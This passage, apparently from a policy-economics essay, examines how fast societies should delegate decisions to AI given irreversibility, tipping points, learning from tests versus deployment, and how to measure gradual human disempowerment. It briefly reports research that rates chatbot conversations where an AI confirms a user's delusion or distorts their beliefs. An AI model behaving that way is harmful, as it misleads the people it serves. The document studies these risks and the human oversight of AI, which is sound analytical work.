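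Pollution policy is more complicated because a government can regret both its emissions and its efforts to prevent them. In *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, Kolstad (1996) showed that a society that expects to learn more may emit less now, in case the damage proves lasting, or invest less in pollution control, in case the equipment proves useless. According to Pindyck's summaries of Kolstad's work, faster learning lowers present emissions if the policy has no sunk costs, but has an ambiguous effect if it does. In a numerical climate model, Kolstad found that only the sunk cost of equipment mattered, because the climate changed so slowly that society could always make up for early emissions by cutting a little more later.

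Attitudes to risk matter as well. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, studied a product that people enjoy now but that may prove toxic as it accumulates. Better science has two opposing effects even if nothing is irreversible. People expect to manage the risk better, so they worry less about the future and consume more today. But their future exposure also becomes harder to predict, because it will depend on what scientists find, which encourages them to consume less.

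Gollier and colleagues found that holding back is better only if people's prudence is more than twice their aversion to risk. Prudence here measures how strongly people save against an uncertain future. For a standard family of preferences, the condition requires a coefficient of relative risk aversion below 1. The estimates they cite range from 0.1 to 100, so they don't establish whether this condition holds. In one of their simulations, with a coefficient of 0.5, better information cuts present consumption from 10 to 4, and to less than 2 if people can't remove the toxic stock. With a coefficient of 2, better information increases consumption if there is no irreversibility, and has a mixed effect if there is.

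*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a later discussion paper, is more favourable to caution. It finds that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists had recognized, and that it holds whenever information is worth more to someone with more flexibility. But the effect fails if people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

The running example avoids these complications by assuming that society is indifferent to risk and chooses between a full intervention and none. Neither assumption holds for real governments. A legislator therefore can't argue for or against a limit on AI merely by saying that society will know more in ten years. The legislator also has to identify which mistake would be harder to correct. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, for example, that mistake is deploying too much AI.

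### Tipping points

In Pindyck's models without catastrophes, waiting is often best even when the damage never fades. In a version where pollution is permanent and its social cost has 20% volatility, a policy's benefits must be more than twice its cost before the government should adopt it. Pindyck explains that adopting the policy commits the government to reducing emissions for the whole future, whereas waiting another year adds only one year's emissions. Sims and Finnoff (2016), in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, likewise report that sunk costs often have a larger effect than irreversible damage.

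A tipping point weakens the argument for waiting, because the damage may become permanent during one more year of delay. Sims and Finnoff (2014), in *Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy*, use two thresholds to describe the problem. The economic threshold is the level of damage at which a policy becomes worth its sunk cost, and the environmental threshold is the level at which the damage becomes irreversible. A society that follows the usual rule for waiting will act in time to prevent irreversible damage only if the economic threshold comes first.

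Sims and Finnoff apply this to Asian carp, an invasive fish that has spread north through the Mississippi River and could reach the Great Lakes through a connecting waterway. Conventional wisdom holds that the carp would be impossible to eradicate once established there. Keeping them out is expensive and the money is hard to recover, so Sims and Finnoff ask whether these sunk costs make the invasion inevitable.

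For the benefit agency, the economic threshold might be the point at which drills and appeals provide enough evidence to justify paying for human caseworkers again. The point of no return might be the retirement of the last person able to train new ones. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance*, a 2026 textbook, describes a related trade-off in climate policy, where waiting can be best when people learn fast and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and fast tipping risks favour early action.

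Society may also have passed the tipping point already without knowing it. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, compare this to a skater on thin ice. The first crack triggers the catastrophe, but the ice may hold for a while. In their model, nobody sees the crack, and the planner can only estimate the chance that past actions have caused one. A higher chance makes the planner more cautious if restraint would make the eventual catastrophe less severe. If restraint would do little to reduce the damage, the planner instead becomes more fatalistic, because it seems best to enjoy the benefits while they last.

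In the more cautious case, the best policy can begin with strict limits and relax them later, because each year without a catastrophe makes it less likely that earlier actions triggered one. This inference would be weaker for gradual disempowerment if people lost influence without any visible event. Still, the suspicion that society has already gone too far supports a limit on delegation only if the limit would preserve some influence.

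Such results depend on a tipping point that economists have usually assumed. Pindyck noted in 2006 that studies of climate catastrophes supported stricter policy but had mostly not inferred those catastrophes from evidence. A point of no return for human influence has also mostly been assumed rather than inferred from evidence.

### Losses of influence that are hard to undo

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the term "permanent disempowerment" only for cases in which people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way of ever regaining it. Dependence on AI or temporary delegation isn't enough. By this standard, a ministry that uses AI for every decision is not permanently disempowered if it could hire and train people to take over within a few years.

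Some changes look permanent only because nobody has a reason to reverse them. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, a 2026 model of how organizations divide work between people and machines, describes one such case as the "irreversibility of automation". Once an AI agent does a task at a lower risk-adjusted cost than a person, giving the task back to that person is never the cheapest option. The result assumes that human costs stay fixed and that switching is nearly free. New regulation, better-trained workers or a greater risk from AI could change the outcome. For this kind of loss, a later law could work almost as well as an early one, so e2 would stay close to 90%.

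Lost skills are harder to recover, as in the benefit agency, where some of what the caseworkers knew was never written down. Pollution in Pindyck's example fades by 1% or 2% a year without any effort, but lost casework skills don't return on their own. A later limit on delegation might still work, but some of the loss would occur while the agency rebuilt its staff, which would lower e2, though not to zero.

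Losing the power to change the rules would be the hardest loss to undo, since people need that power to repair the others. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a cycle in which institutions with less capacity delegate more, and so lose still more capacity, until machines make the decisions that matter, even though elections and budgets continue. If this happened, damage would keep growing after the original mistake, and e2 could approach zero. The mechanism is plausible for a single agency, but its extension to a whole government relies on a scenario set around 2049, which a legislature can't use to judge how close the point of no return is.

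These differences suggest treating some uses of AI more strictly than others. An office that uses AI to draft routine letters can probably go back to human drafting easily. A government that lets AI run its elections, courts or budget oversight risks damaging the institutions it would use to correct its other mistakes. Early limits protect more in these areas, even if the probability of harm is the same.

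### Rules that are hard to repeal

The cost of a limit can be large without being sunk. Pindyck distinguishes equipment that a company must buy at the start from costs that arise year by year. If a government can stop a yearly cost by repealing the policy, it can recover the part it hasn't yet spent. Much of the cost of a limit on delegation would be yearly. The benefit agency would go on paying caseworkers whom software could have replaced, and it could stop if it later found that it could safely do without them. It wouldn't recover the wages it had already paid or compensate claimants for slower decisions. The 10 in the example is the present value of the whole cost, including future years, so a society that could lift the limit soon after good news might well recover half.

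Other measures commit a society more firmly. If a ban leads a company to close a research centre and its staff to leave the country, lifting the ban won't immediately bring them back. A requirement to build special hardware can leave firms with equipment that has no other use. Pindyck also observes that firms and consumers who expect a possible repeal will delay some irreversible spending, which makes more of the policy's cost recoverable. This helps if the policy turns out to be unnecessary, but it may weaken the policy in the meantime.

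A law that can be repealed is still irreversible in practice if the legislature never repeals it. In an earlier abstract of the 2016 paper, Sims lists political inflexibility, along with sunk costs, as a reason environmental policies are hard to undo. A limit on AI might create jobs for inspectors and auditors who would oppose its repeal, and it might protect professions that have their own reasons to keep machines out. Its proponents can partly answer this objection by adding a sunset clause, which makes the limit expire unless the legislature renews it.

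A rule that is easy to repeal also has a disadvantage, because later officials may misjudge the risk. Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Institutional Design For Environmental Acts*, model a series of officials who manage a risk with a hidden tipping point. Each new official ignores the fact that no catastrophe has happened so far. If officials are too pessimistic, they think the tipping point has probably been passed and see little reason for restraint. A temporary cap on early actions that they can't lift then often improves the result. If they are too optimistic that it hasn't been passed, they hold back too much, and the model can instead justify a minimum level of activity. A case for binding future governments therefore has to specify which mistake they are likely to make.

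### Would this reasoning have delayed the industrial revolution?

A common objection is that people could have used the same argument against the industrial revolution, which changed society in ways that nobody could foresee or fully reverse. If governments had delayed every large change to keep their options open, they would have blocked much of the material and social progress of the last 250 years.

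The calculation doesn't support such a general rule. In the example, intervening now is worse than never intervening if it costs more than the expected loss of 18 that it prevents. For a government in 1780, the cost of holding back industry would have included decades of lost growth, and people had no specific reason to expect a loss large enough to outweigh it. Delay would also have helped little unless somebody learned from it, and eighteenth-century institutions probably couldn't have studied the effects of factories before there were many of them.

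Some people reply that the good result is clear only in hindsight and that caution might still have been reasonable at the time. This is fair, but many feared technologies turned out well, and anyone estimating the probability that AI will cause lasting disempowerment should take that into account.

Kulveit and colleagues think the comparison fails for another reason. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into work that machines couldn't do. Labour's share of American national income stayed around 60% for more than a century. Because economies and states still needed people, governments could correct many mistakes late, which in the terms of the example means e2 was high. Britain appointed its first factory inspectors in 1833, decades after the first mills opened. If AI can replace people in nearly every role, a late correction may be much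 less effective. This reply depends on a forecast about AI, so anyone who expects new kinds of human work to appear again has less reason to accept it.

The objection is more persuasive when the delay itself does irreversible harm. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. People who die while waiting for better medicine can't benefit if the technology later proves safe. Considering only the interests of people who already exist, Bostrom finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting, although many versions of his model favour a brief pause once the capability exists. His argument applies most strongly to measures that would slow AI research as a whole. A rule requiring people rather than AI to decide benefit claims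 could leave medical research untouched, so its downside would be much closer to the expense of caseworkers' wages than to the deaths a general delay might cause.

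## What is learned from time, from tests and from deployment

How fast society should deploy AI depends on where news about disempowerment comes from, but the examples so far have assumed that it simply arrives. Learning by waiting means gaining information that comes with time, research or testing, whatever the scale of deployment. Learning by deployment means gaining information that comes only from wide use of the technology. For the benefit agency, researchers can measure in a laboratory how often the software misreads a medical report, but they can't find out there whether caseworkers will still be able to decide claims after five years of signing its drafts.

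This difference matters in the running example. Acting now has an expected cost of 8 instead of 12 if the society can recover half the cost of an unnecessary intervention. But it can recover that money only if it learns, while the limit on delegation is in force, that the threat isn't real. If the society can learn this only from agencies that delegate, a complete limit prevents it from getting the evidence that would justify lifting the limit, and the expected cost goes back up to 12.

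### Learning as time passes

Acemoglu and Lensman model learning by waiting. In their economy, each of many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have very harmful uses. Society initially assigns a probability μ to a disaster coming. If one is coming, it arrives at a random time, with a chance of about λ each year. When it strikes, a sector using the new technology has a probability η of being unable to switch back.

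As long as no disaster happens, the belief μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). In the numerical example, the belief starts at 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and a disaster takes 20 years on average, so λ is 5% a year. The belief falls by 0.8 percentage points a year at first and is about 8% after 20 years without a disaster.

Suppose a sector would produce O this year with the old technology and N with the new one, and that a disaster would do damage of h times N. Acemoglu and Lensman concentrate on damage at least as large as the sector's output, so h is 1 or more. The sector should switch when

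N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (h − 1)N/(ρ − g_N)]

Here ρ is the discount rate, and g_O and g_N are the growth rates of the old and new technologies. The left side is this year's gain from switching. The right side is the chance that a disaster strikes this year and traps the sector, multiplied by the present value of what the sector would then lose.

In the example, the discount rate is 4%, the old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, and half of the sectors that have switched can't go back after a disaster. Consider a sector in year 20 that would produce 100 with the old technology. The new one would produce almost 113, a gain of almost 13. The chance that a disaster strikes that year and traps the sector is about 0.2%. If the damage would equal the sector's output, a trapped sector loses 5,000 in present value. The expected loss is then about 10.5, less than the gain,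 so the sector should switch. If the damage would be twice its output, the expected loss is about 27, and the sector should wait until about year 29.

Adoption is therefore gradual, starting in the sectors where a disaster would do least harm. By this rule, the first sectors switch in about year 18, half have switched by year 35, and the last follow in about year 43. Adoption speeds up because each time the belief halves, society can accept roughly twice as much potential damage in the next sector, so later halvings admit more sectors than earlier ones.

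This path depends on Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption, made partly to keep the mathematics manageable, that people learn equally fast however many sectors use the technology. No sector uses it for the first 18 years of the example, yet the belief falls from 20% to 9%. They argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without wide adoption. This is plausible for cyberattacks, which researchers can demonstrate with a single system, but much less plausible for mass unemployment, which is also on their list of possible harms. If the belief stayed at 20% until somebody used the technology, every sector would wait under the same rule until about year 37, when the new technology would be 25% more productive than the old one.

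### Faster progress and slower adoption

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, faster technological progress can, surprisingly, justify slower adoption, for two reasons. First, they assume that damage grows with the technology's capabilities, as when better language models produce more convincing disinformation, so a faster-growing technology would do more harm in sectors that could not stop using it. Second, fast growth moves most of the technology's benefits into the distant future, so delaying adoption by a few years at the start has little effect on the total benefits.

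The paper finds that full adoption takes about 40 years for the technology that grows by 2.6% a year and almost 60 years for the one that grows by 3.8%. The table below shows the dates its formula gives. The last column uses a discount rate of 5% instead of 4%.

| Growth of the new technology | First sectors switch | Half have switched | All have switched | All have switched, at a 5% discount rate |
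|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | Year 18 | Year 35 | Year 43 | Year 36 |
| 3.8% a year | Year 9 | Year 48 | Year 59 | Year 32 |

Sectors start adopting the faster technology earlier because it soon becomes much more productive than the old one. The slower technology overtakes it in about year 22, when only about 7% of sectors have adopted either.

At a 5% discount rate, however, the faster technology reaches full adoption first. The long delay in the original example comes largely from a growth rate of 3.8%, which is very close to the discount rate of 4%. A permanent harm that grows almost as fast as society discounts it has a very large present value, here 500 times its current yearly amount, compared with 71 times for the slower technology. The result is a warning that rapid progress doesn't always justify rapid adoption, but it doesn't establish that society should adopt AI more slowly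 whenever AI improves faster.

The case for delaying adoption also depends on the damage being large. Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth speeds up adoption when the damage a disaster would do to a sector is smaller than the new technology's output there. They add that if the size of the damage is uncertain, any chance that it is large lengthens the best delay, even when the expected damage is small.

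Firms left to themselves would move faster than the model recommends, because they bear only part of the damage. In one example in the paper, a firm's own loss is the square root of the social damage, so a sector that would do damage equal to four times its output bears only half of that damage. By the model's formula, the slower technology would then reach every sector by about year 31 instead of year 43. Firms may also adopt the technology in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman point out that AI disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. A uniform tax can't correct the order, so they suggest barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a certain date and letting the others choose freely.

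### Harm that shows only in use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) starts from the opposite assumption, that people can discover a harm only by using AI. In its two-period model, society chooses the share x of possible uses to allow in the first period, then chooses again in the second. Full deployment brings a benefit b in each period and does damage d if AI is harmful, which has prior probability μ. If AI is harmful, society receives a warning with probability x. Society values the second period at a fraction δ of the first.

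In this example, the benefit is 1, the damage is 4, the discount factor δ is 0.9 and the prior is 25%. The expected damage therefore equals the benefit. A society that could never learn would be indifferent between deploying AI everywhere and not deploying it at all, so any gain comes from learning.

If society can reverse deployment, its expected gain is

V = x(b − μd) + δ[(1 − μx)b − μ(1 − x)d]

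The part before the bracket is the net benefit in the first period, which is zero here. The bracket covers the second period, in which society uses AI everywhere unless it has received a warning. It receives none with probability 1 − μx, and with probability μ(1 − x) a harm has stayed hidden. With these numbers, the formula reduces to 0.675x, so society should deploy AI fully in the first period. By the second period, it will know for certain whether AI is harmful and can withdraw it if so.

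If deployment is irreversible, a warning comes too late for the uses that society has already allowed. They go on losing d − b in the second period, which subtracts δμx²(d − b) from the expected gain. The formula becomes 0.675x(1 − x), which is highest when society deploys half. Deploying more would make a warning more likely but leave less to protect once it came. For other numbers, the best share is

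x = 1/2 + (b − μd)/(2δμ(d − b))

as long as this lies between 0 and 1 and gives a better result than never deploying. If half of the possible uses produce no warning, the belief that AI is harmful falls from 25% to about 14%, and society deploys the rest.

Gans also considers "lab learning", his term for the kind of learning that Acemoglu and Lensman assume, in which a laboratory detects a harm with probability s, whatever the level of deployment. If deployment is irreversible, the expected gain is 0.675s(1 − x). Early use adds no information and increases the number of uses that society can't undo, so the best policy is to deploy nothing in the first period, then everything in the second if the laboratory has found no harm.

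| How society learns | Can it reverse deployment? | Best share in the first period | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Yes or no | Any | 0 |
| From use | Yes | 100% | 0.675 |
| From use | No | 50% | 0.169 |
| In a laboratory that detects every harm | No | 0% | 0.675 |

Two people who agree on the benefit, the damage and its probability can still recommend anything from full deployment to none. When deployment is irreversible, waiting for test results is better than learning from use if laboratory tests detect more than a quarter of harms.

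The best choice also depends on the prior probability of harm. If deployment is reversible and the benefit, damage and discount factor are the same, society should deploy fully when that probability is below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb), or about 39%, and otherwise not at all. The 2024 draft prints this limit with a minus sign in the denominator, which would raise it to 61%, but that contradicts the draft's own formula for the expected gain. At a prior of 50%, full deployment would lose 0.55 on average.

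If deployment is irreversible and society learns from use, it should deploy fully when the prior is below about 15%, partially when it is between 15% and 29%, and not at all when it is higher. The draft puts the upper limit at 33% because it doesn't compare partial deployment with never deploying. Without learning, society should deploy fully below 25% and not at all above it. The prospect of learning therefore makes an optimistic society more cautious and a mildly pessimistic one bolder. At a prior of 20%, society should deploy about 69% instead of everything, and at 28% it should deploy about 42% instead of nothing.

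The journal Economic Policy, for which Gans wrote the paper, summarises his finding by saying that learning from use turns the precautionary argument "on its head". That is true when harms are reversible. The published version, Gans (2025), likewise concludes that such learning generally favours faster adoption. For harms that society can't undo, his model supports only the narrower claim that some early use can be worth its risk because of what it reveals.

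### Whether society can change course after learning

Societies can abandon some harmful technologies much more easily than others. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), Gans recalls that governments replaced both leaded petrol and the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, even though the alternatives cost more at the time. Petrol engines were harder to replace. Electric cars competed with them in the early twentieth century, and people have known for decades that petrol cars pollute more, but a significant switch began only recently. The United States chose light-water reactors for its submarines, which led private companies to develop the same design for electricity, and other designs that were probably safer fell behind.

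In these cases, society learned from use about the technology it had adopted, but little about the alternatives. If nobody drives electric cars, they remain unproven, while petrol stations and repair shops make petrol cars harder to give up. A government that learns by deploying AI in benefit offices faces the same difficulty if it lets the manual procedure lapse. It may learn that the software causes harm, but not whether a better-staffed office would have done well.

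Governments can reduce the damage by preparing for it. Gans suggests investing in cybersecurity, social insurance and the capacity to regulate quickly. In his model, preparation also makes learning from reversible deployment less valuable. If preparation cut the damage in the example from 4 to 2, AI would be worth more overall, but the gain from learning would fall from 0.675 to 0.225 because society would have less harm to avoid.

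Laboratory knowledge can also go out of date. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models safety research whose findings lose value as AI becomes more capable. If half of what researchers know survives each unit of progress, only an eighth survives three units. A later pause can then be more productive, since its findings have less time to become obsolete and stronger models may help with the research. But delaying the pause leaves society unprotected from earlier hazards. If research is equally productive at every stage and its findings keep their full value, learning first is best.

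### How large a trial must be

Gans assumes that the chance of a warning rises in proportion to use, so a trial in 1% of agencies would detect a harm 1% of the time. Many harms are easier to detect. If software wrongly rejects every tenth claim, a single office will notice within a week.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models beta testing, the release of a product to a limited group of users before everyone else. In one version of the model, a test on a share x of the population reveals the harm with probability x^a, where a is less than 1. The smaller a is, the more likely a small test is to reveal the harm.

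Their learning curve fits into Gans's example. If deployment is irreversible, the best share to deploy first becomes a/(1 + a), where a is the curve's exponent. With an exponent of 1, the share is a half, as under Gans's own assumption, and the expected gain is 0.169. With an exponent of 0.5, the share falls to a third and the gain rises to 0.26. With an exponent of 0.1, the share is only 9% and the gain is 0.48. When small trials are informative, society can learn most of what it needs while leaving most agencies as they are.

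Guerreiro and colleagues also derive a rule for how large a test should be when society can reverse it. The size depends on the ratio of the expected future gain per person from better information to the expected net harm of exposing one more user now. If the exponent is 0.5 and the ratio is 0.4, the test should cover 4% of the population. A developer who thinks the ratio is twice as high would choose 16%. In the model, developers tend to overestimate the ratio because they ignore most of the harm to other people and are more optimistic about how large that harm is.

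Firms sometimes hold back voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues say that people often found this implausible when they first presented their paper. They now cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of the Claude Mythos model, announced in April 2026, as a real case of what their own model predicts. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* gives another reason for firms to experiment. A pilot reduces immediate profit, but the firm learns how the technology works in its own organization. Rapid progress can therefore justify more pilots without justifying a full commitment.

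Guerreiro and colleagues model irreversibility by removing the second period, so the regulator can only allow or forbid the release and has no later decision that a test could improve. In Gans's model, deployment is irreversible only for the uses that have already begun, and society can still protect the rest. For public administration, Gans's version seems more realistic as long as the trial is small. If 5 of 100 benefit agencies lose the ability to decide claims, the other 95 can lend them staff and stop buying the software. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small experiments that could identify harms while it is still possible to limit them.

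A trial also has to run long enough. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that short-run harm equals long-run harm plus an error that averages zero. A slow loss of skill doesn't fit this assumption, because its early effects would always be smaller than its later ones. A six-month test would then reassure the regulator too easily, however many people took part.

### Firms that know more than regulators

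Evidence from a deployment often reaches the developer first. For example, the company that supplies the benefit software can see in its logs how often caseworkers change a draft, while the ministry may never ask for that information. The company also profits from further sales, so it may continue the deployment when the same information would lead the ministry to stop.

Guerreiro and colleagues show that a tax can fail to align the interests of developers and regulators when they disagree about the risk. If a developer has to pay for harm after it occurs, an optimistic developer expects to owe little and releases the product anyway. If the tax depends instead on what the developer says it expects, developers can lower their bill by pretending to be more pessimistic than they are. The regulator does better by requiring a test of limited size and using the results to approve or withdraw the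 product, because it then doesn't need to know what the developer believes. More than 50 financial regulators already run "sandboxes", in which firms try out products on a limited number of customers, and the European Union's AI Act provides for similar arrangements.

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) models a firm that learns privately as it develops a technology. The regulator doesn't know what the firm may discover, how fast, or whether it can discover anything at all. In this model, the rule that gives the regulator the best result in the worst case is a fixed fee for taking part and a hard quota on how far development may go.

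The fee is the same however far the firm develops the technology, so it doesn't influence the firm's decision to stop early. In the model, the firm always wants at least as much development as the regulator does. If bad news persuades the firm to stop, the regulator would therefore want to stop too, and the rule should not discourage stopping. The quota protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call "weak optimism", where the firm is just confident enough to continue but the regulator would stop if it held the same belief.

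The following illustration uses one of their examples with invented numbers. For each unit of development, the firm and the public each gain 1 if the technology is beneficial and lose 1 if it is harmful. If it is harmful, the public also loses 0.01 times the square of the amount of development, because large mistakes do disproportionate damage. If the firm thinks the technology has a 55% chance of being beneficial, it expects to gain 0.1 from every further unit and wants to continue without limit. The public's expected gain peaks at about 11 units, and at 100 units the public expects to lose 35. The firm is honest and calculates correctly, but it doesn't bear the additional loss, so without a quota nothing makes it stop.

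When the regulator also learns, Koh and Sanguanmoo find that it should raise or lower the quota according to its own beliefs, an idea related to the adaptive speed limits they developed later. The regulator therefore needs its own expertise, since it can't treat a firm's growing confidence as evidence that the technology is safe. For instance, a ministry that buys software to process benefit claims could let the software decide a fifth of them, and raise that share only after the ministry's own staff have passed a drill.

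### Jobs, public administration and culture

We learn about job displacement mostly through deployment. A laboratory test can show that AI drafts a contract as well as a junior lawyer, but not whether law firms will then hire fewer lawyers or cut their prices and attract more work. Economic Policy's *AI harms and adoption* names the replacement of workers as a harm that is hard to assess without real market deployment. Companies can also hire people again, at least for a few years, so Gans's argument for early use is strongest for job displacement.

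Even here, economists may learn less from full deployment than his model suggests. If every employer adopts AI in the same year, they have no unaffected group for comparison and may struggle to separate the effect of AI from that of a recession. Governments can't control when most private firms adopt AI, but they could introduce it in public employment offices region by region and compare the results. The model assumes that more use always brings more information, but this assumption fails when the last regions adopt AI and no comparison group remains.

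Measuring dependence in public administration takes both drills and time, because drills can detect lost skills only in agencies that have used the software long enough to lose them. Governments learn nothing by waiting if no agency delegates, and they learn little about the effects of ten years of delegation from one year of it, even if every agency takes part. It would probably be most useful for a few agencies to delegate for many years, with regular drills, while similar agencies keep deciding claims by hand. The public would give up some of the savings from automation, but any warning would come while most of the state could still act on it, and the state would keep the staff it would need if the drills went badly.

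Cultural influence is the hardest of the three to study in advance. Psychologists can test whether a conversation with a chatbot changes someone's opinion, but they can't reproduce in a laboratory what happens when most people get their news, advice and entertainment from a few AI systems, and when writers and politicians adapt to what those systems favour. Gans gives the similar example of a social media algorithm that looks innocuous in the short term but changes behaviour more broadly once in general use. A small trial would miss such effects because they depend on how many other people use the same system.

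The learning curve from the beta-testing model can represent this kind of harm if the exponent is greater than 1, a case that Guerreiro and colleagues exclude. In Gans's irreversible example, with an exponent of 3, deploying AI in half of all uses would reveal a harm only one time in eight. The best share of uses to deploy first rises to 75%, but the expected gain falls to 0.07. If the prior probability of harm were 27% instead of 25%, never deploying would be better. The argument that society must use AI to learn about it is therefore weak where harm is hard to undo and appears only near full adoption, when little would be left to protect.

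Gradual disempowerment also concerns who holds power, but Gans explicitly leaves the concentration of economic and political power out of his analysis. He is unsure whether learning about a technology, in a laboratory or in the market, could guide policy on this concentration, and he expects that addressing it would require broader institutional change. If he is right, a government that postpones limits on concentrated power can't assume that tests or wider deployment will provide the clearer evidence it is waiting for, and waiting may have almost no option value.

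## Why signs of disempowerment may come late

A government that waits for clearer evidence of disempowerment is relying on getting it in time to act. It needs an indicator that changes enough when people lose influence to stand out from ordinary variation. Researchers haven't agreed on what to measure, and there are statistical limits on how quickly anyone can detect a small or gradual change.

### What a warning would have to measure

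AI use is the easiest thing to count, but it doesn't by itself show who is in control. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online post, gives the example of people who let AI write all their code. They may have lost control of their software, or they may be getting more of what they want from it. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) describes an MIT study of more than 20 companies in which employees moved into supervisory roles. That finding is just as ambiguous, because supervisors may have gained influence if they can spot and reverse the software's mistakes, but have lost it if they sign whatever it produces.

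*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* doesn't count delegation alone as permanent disempowerment, so a warning has to show both that people have handed over decisions and that they are losing the means to take them back. In the benefit agency, the share of claims that the software decides shows only the handover, while the drill tests whether staff could take the work back.

Nobody can run such a drill on a whole society. Chin and colleagues point out that humanity has no defined seat of authority and no explicit goals, so there is no plan to compare the results with. They treat control at this scale as a collective capacity to set and reset goals. An analyst could observe parts of that capacity, such as whether a newly elected government can still change what an automated agency does.

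The post suggests several measures that track disempowerment more closely than adoption figures do. Researchers could interview people who work with AI, ask them whether they feel disempowered, or test whether they can predict what a system will do. They could also plant mistakes in the cases that human overseers review and count how many the overseers catch. A reply to the post warns that such tests mostly reveal the failures testers expect. The tests may miss an official who notices a real mistake but keeps quiet for fear of liability.

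### Attempts to measure lost influence

Moon and Boudreaux (2026) write in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the RAND Corporation, that no widely accepted metrics exist for the erosion of human decision-making. They propose some from social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a matter by agreeing, and minimal if losing any one member would end that power. Moon and Boudreaux would track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. In the benefit agency, a caseworker and her manager might once have formed the minimal coalition for approving a claim. Once the software decides simple claims alone, the minimal coalition for those claims includes no people.

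However, formal membership in the coalition can be misleading, because a caseworker who must sign every draft still belongs to it even if she hasn't refused one in years. Moon and Boudreaux partly allow for this by also considering AI's control over which options reach people. They recommend that organizations test whether they could restore human decision-making, as the agency's drill does.

Most available figures describe how far AI reaches. *The Delegation Divide* (2026) scores 433 occupations by how much of their work AI agents could take over, then weights the scores by employment in 146 countries. It finds that people could delegate 35.2% of the work at least partly, but only 2.5% fully. These figures show what employers could delegate, not what they have delegated or whether they could reverse it. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) compiles public statistics on AI investment, adoption by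 firms, robots, energy demand and shifts in employment, and describes its approach as diagnostic rather than causal. The website *Tracking AI Influence* collects similar indicators with gradual disempowerment in mind.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The AI Power Disparity Index* argues for an aggregate measure of the power inequalities AI creates, citing indices of how democratic each country is. Such an index could show power moving from citizens to a few companies. That is slightly different from showing that humanity is losing control, because people might still firmly control those companies.

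In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) measured something closer to lost influence, but in individuals. The team, two of whose members also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, used Anthropic's Claude models to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They consider people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own or their actions don't fit their values. Transcripts rarely reveal what users really value, so the team mainly rated each conversation's potential to disempower the user.

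Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI might seriously distort someone's view of reality (such as by confirming a delusion), appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those about software. Users showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and of having acted against their own values in 0.018%. Sharma and colleagues think these last two figures are probably too low, because they could detect such harm only if the user revealed it in the same conversation.

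They also rated more than 500,000 conversations on which users had given feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but they couldn't establish why. New models may have behaved differently, or users may have become more willing to confide in them. The models may also have made fewer plain mistakes, so that users sent less feedback about mistakes and troubling conversations made up more of the sample.

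This is the best evidence so far on individual use, but it reveals little about whether society is losing influence. The study looks at single conversations, and its definition of disempowerment leaves out lost skills unless people need them to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values. Such data might never show, for example, that a caseworker can no longer decide a claim alone.

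### False alarms and delay

Suppose a statistics office publishes a good indicator every quarter, such as the share of planted mistakes that caseworkers miss. The figure varies by chance, so the office has to decide when a rise is real. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, trace the study of this problem, sequential change detection, to factory quality control in the 1920s and 1930s. Walter Shewhart's early method raised an alarm when a single observation fell outside set limits. Because it ignored earlier observations, it could be very slow to detect a small change. A government that waits for a scandal or a serious accident is monitoring AI in roughly this way.

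E. S. Page's cumulative sum procedure, or CuSum, keeps a running total of the evidence for a change. Each observation gets a score, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after the change to its probability before. The score is positive if the observation is more probable after the change and negative if it is more probable before. The total can't fall below zero, and the procedure signals a change when the total passes a threshold.

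A lower threshold detects changes sooner but raises more false alarms. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* with a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of random variation), which is too small to see in a plot of the data. With a threshold of 2, CuSum detects the shift after 60 observations. With a threshold of 1, it would detect the shift much faster, but it raises a false alarm long before anything has changed.

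When false alarms are rare, the shortest achievable delay is roughly

delay ≈ ln(γ)/I

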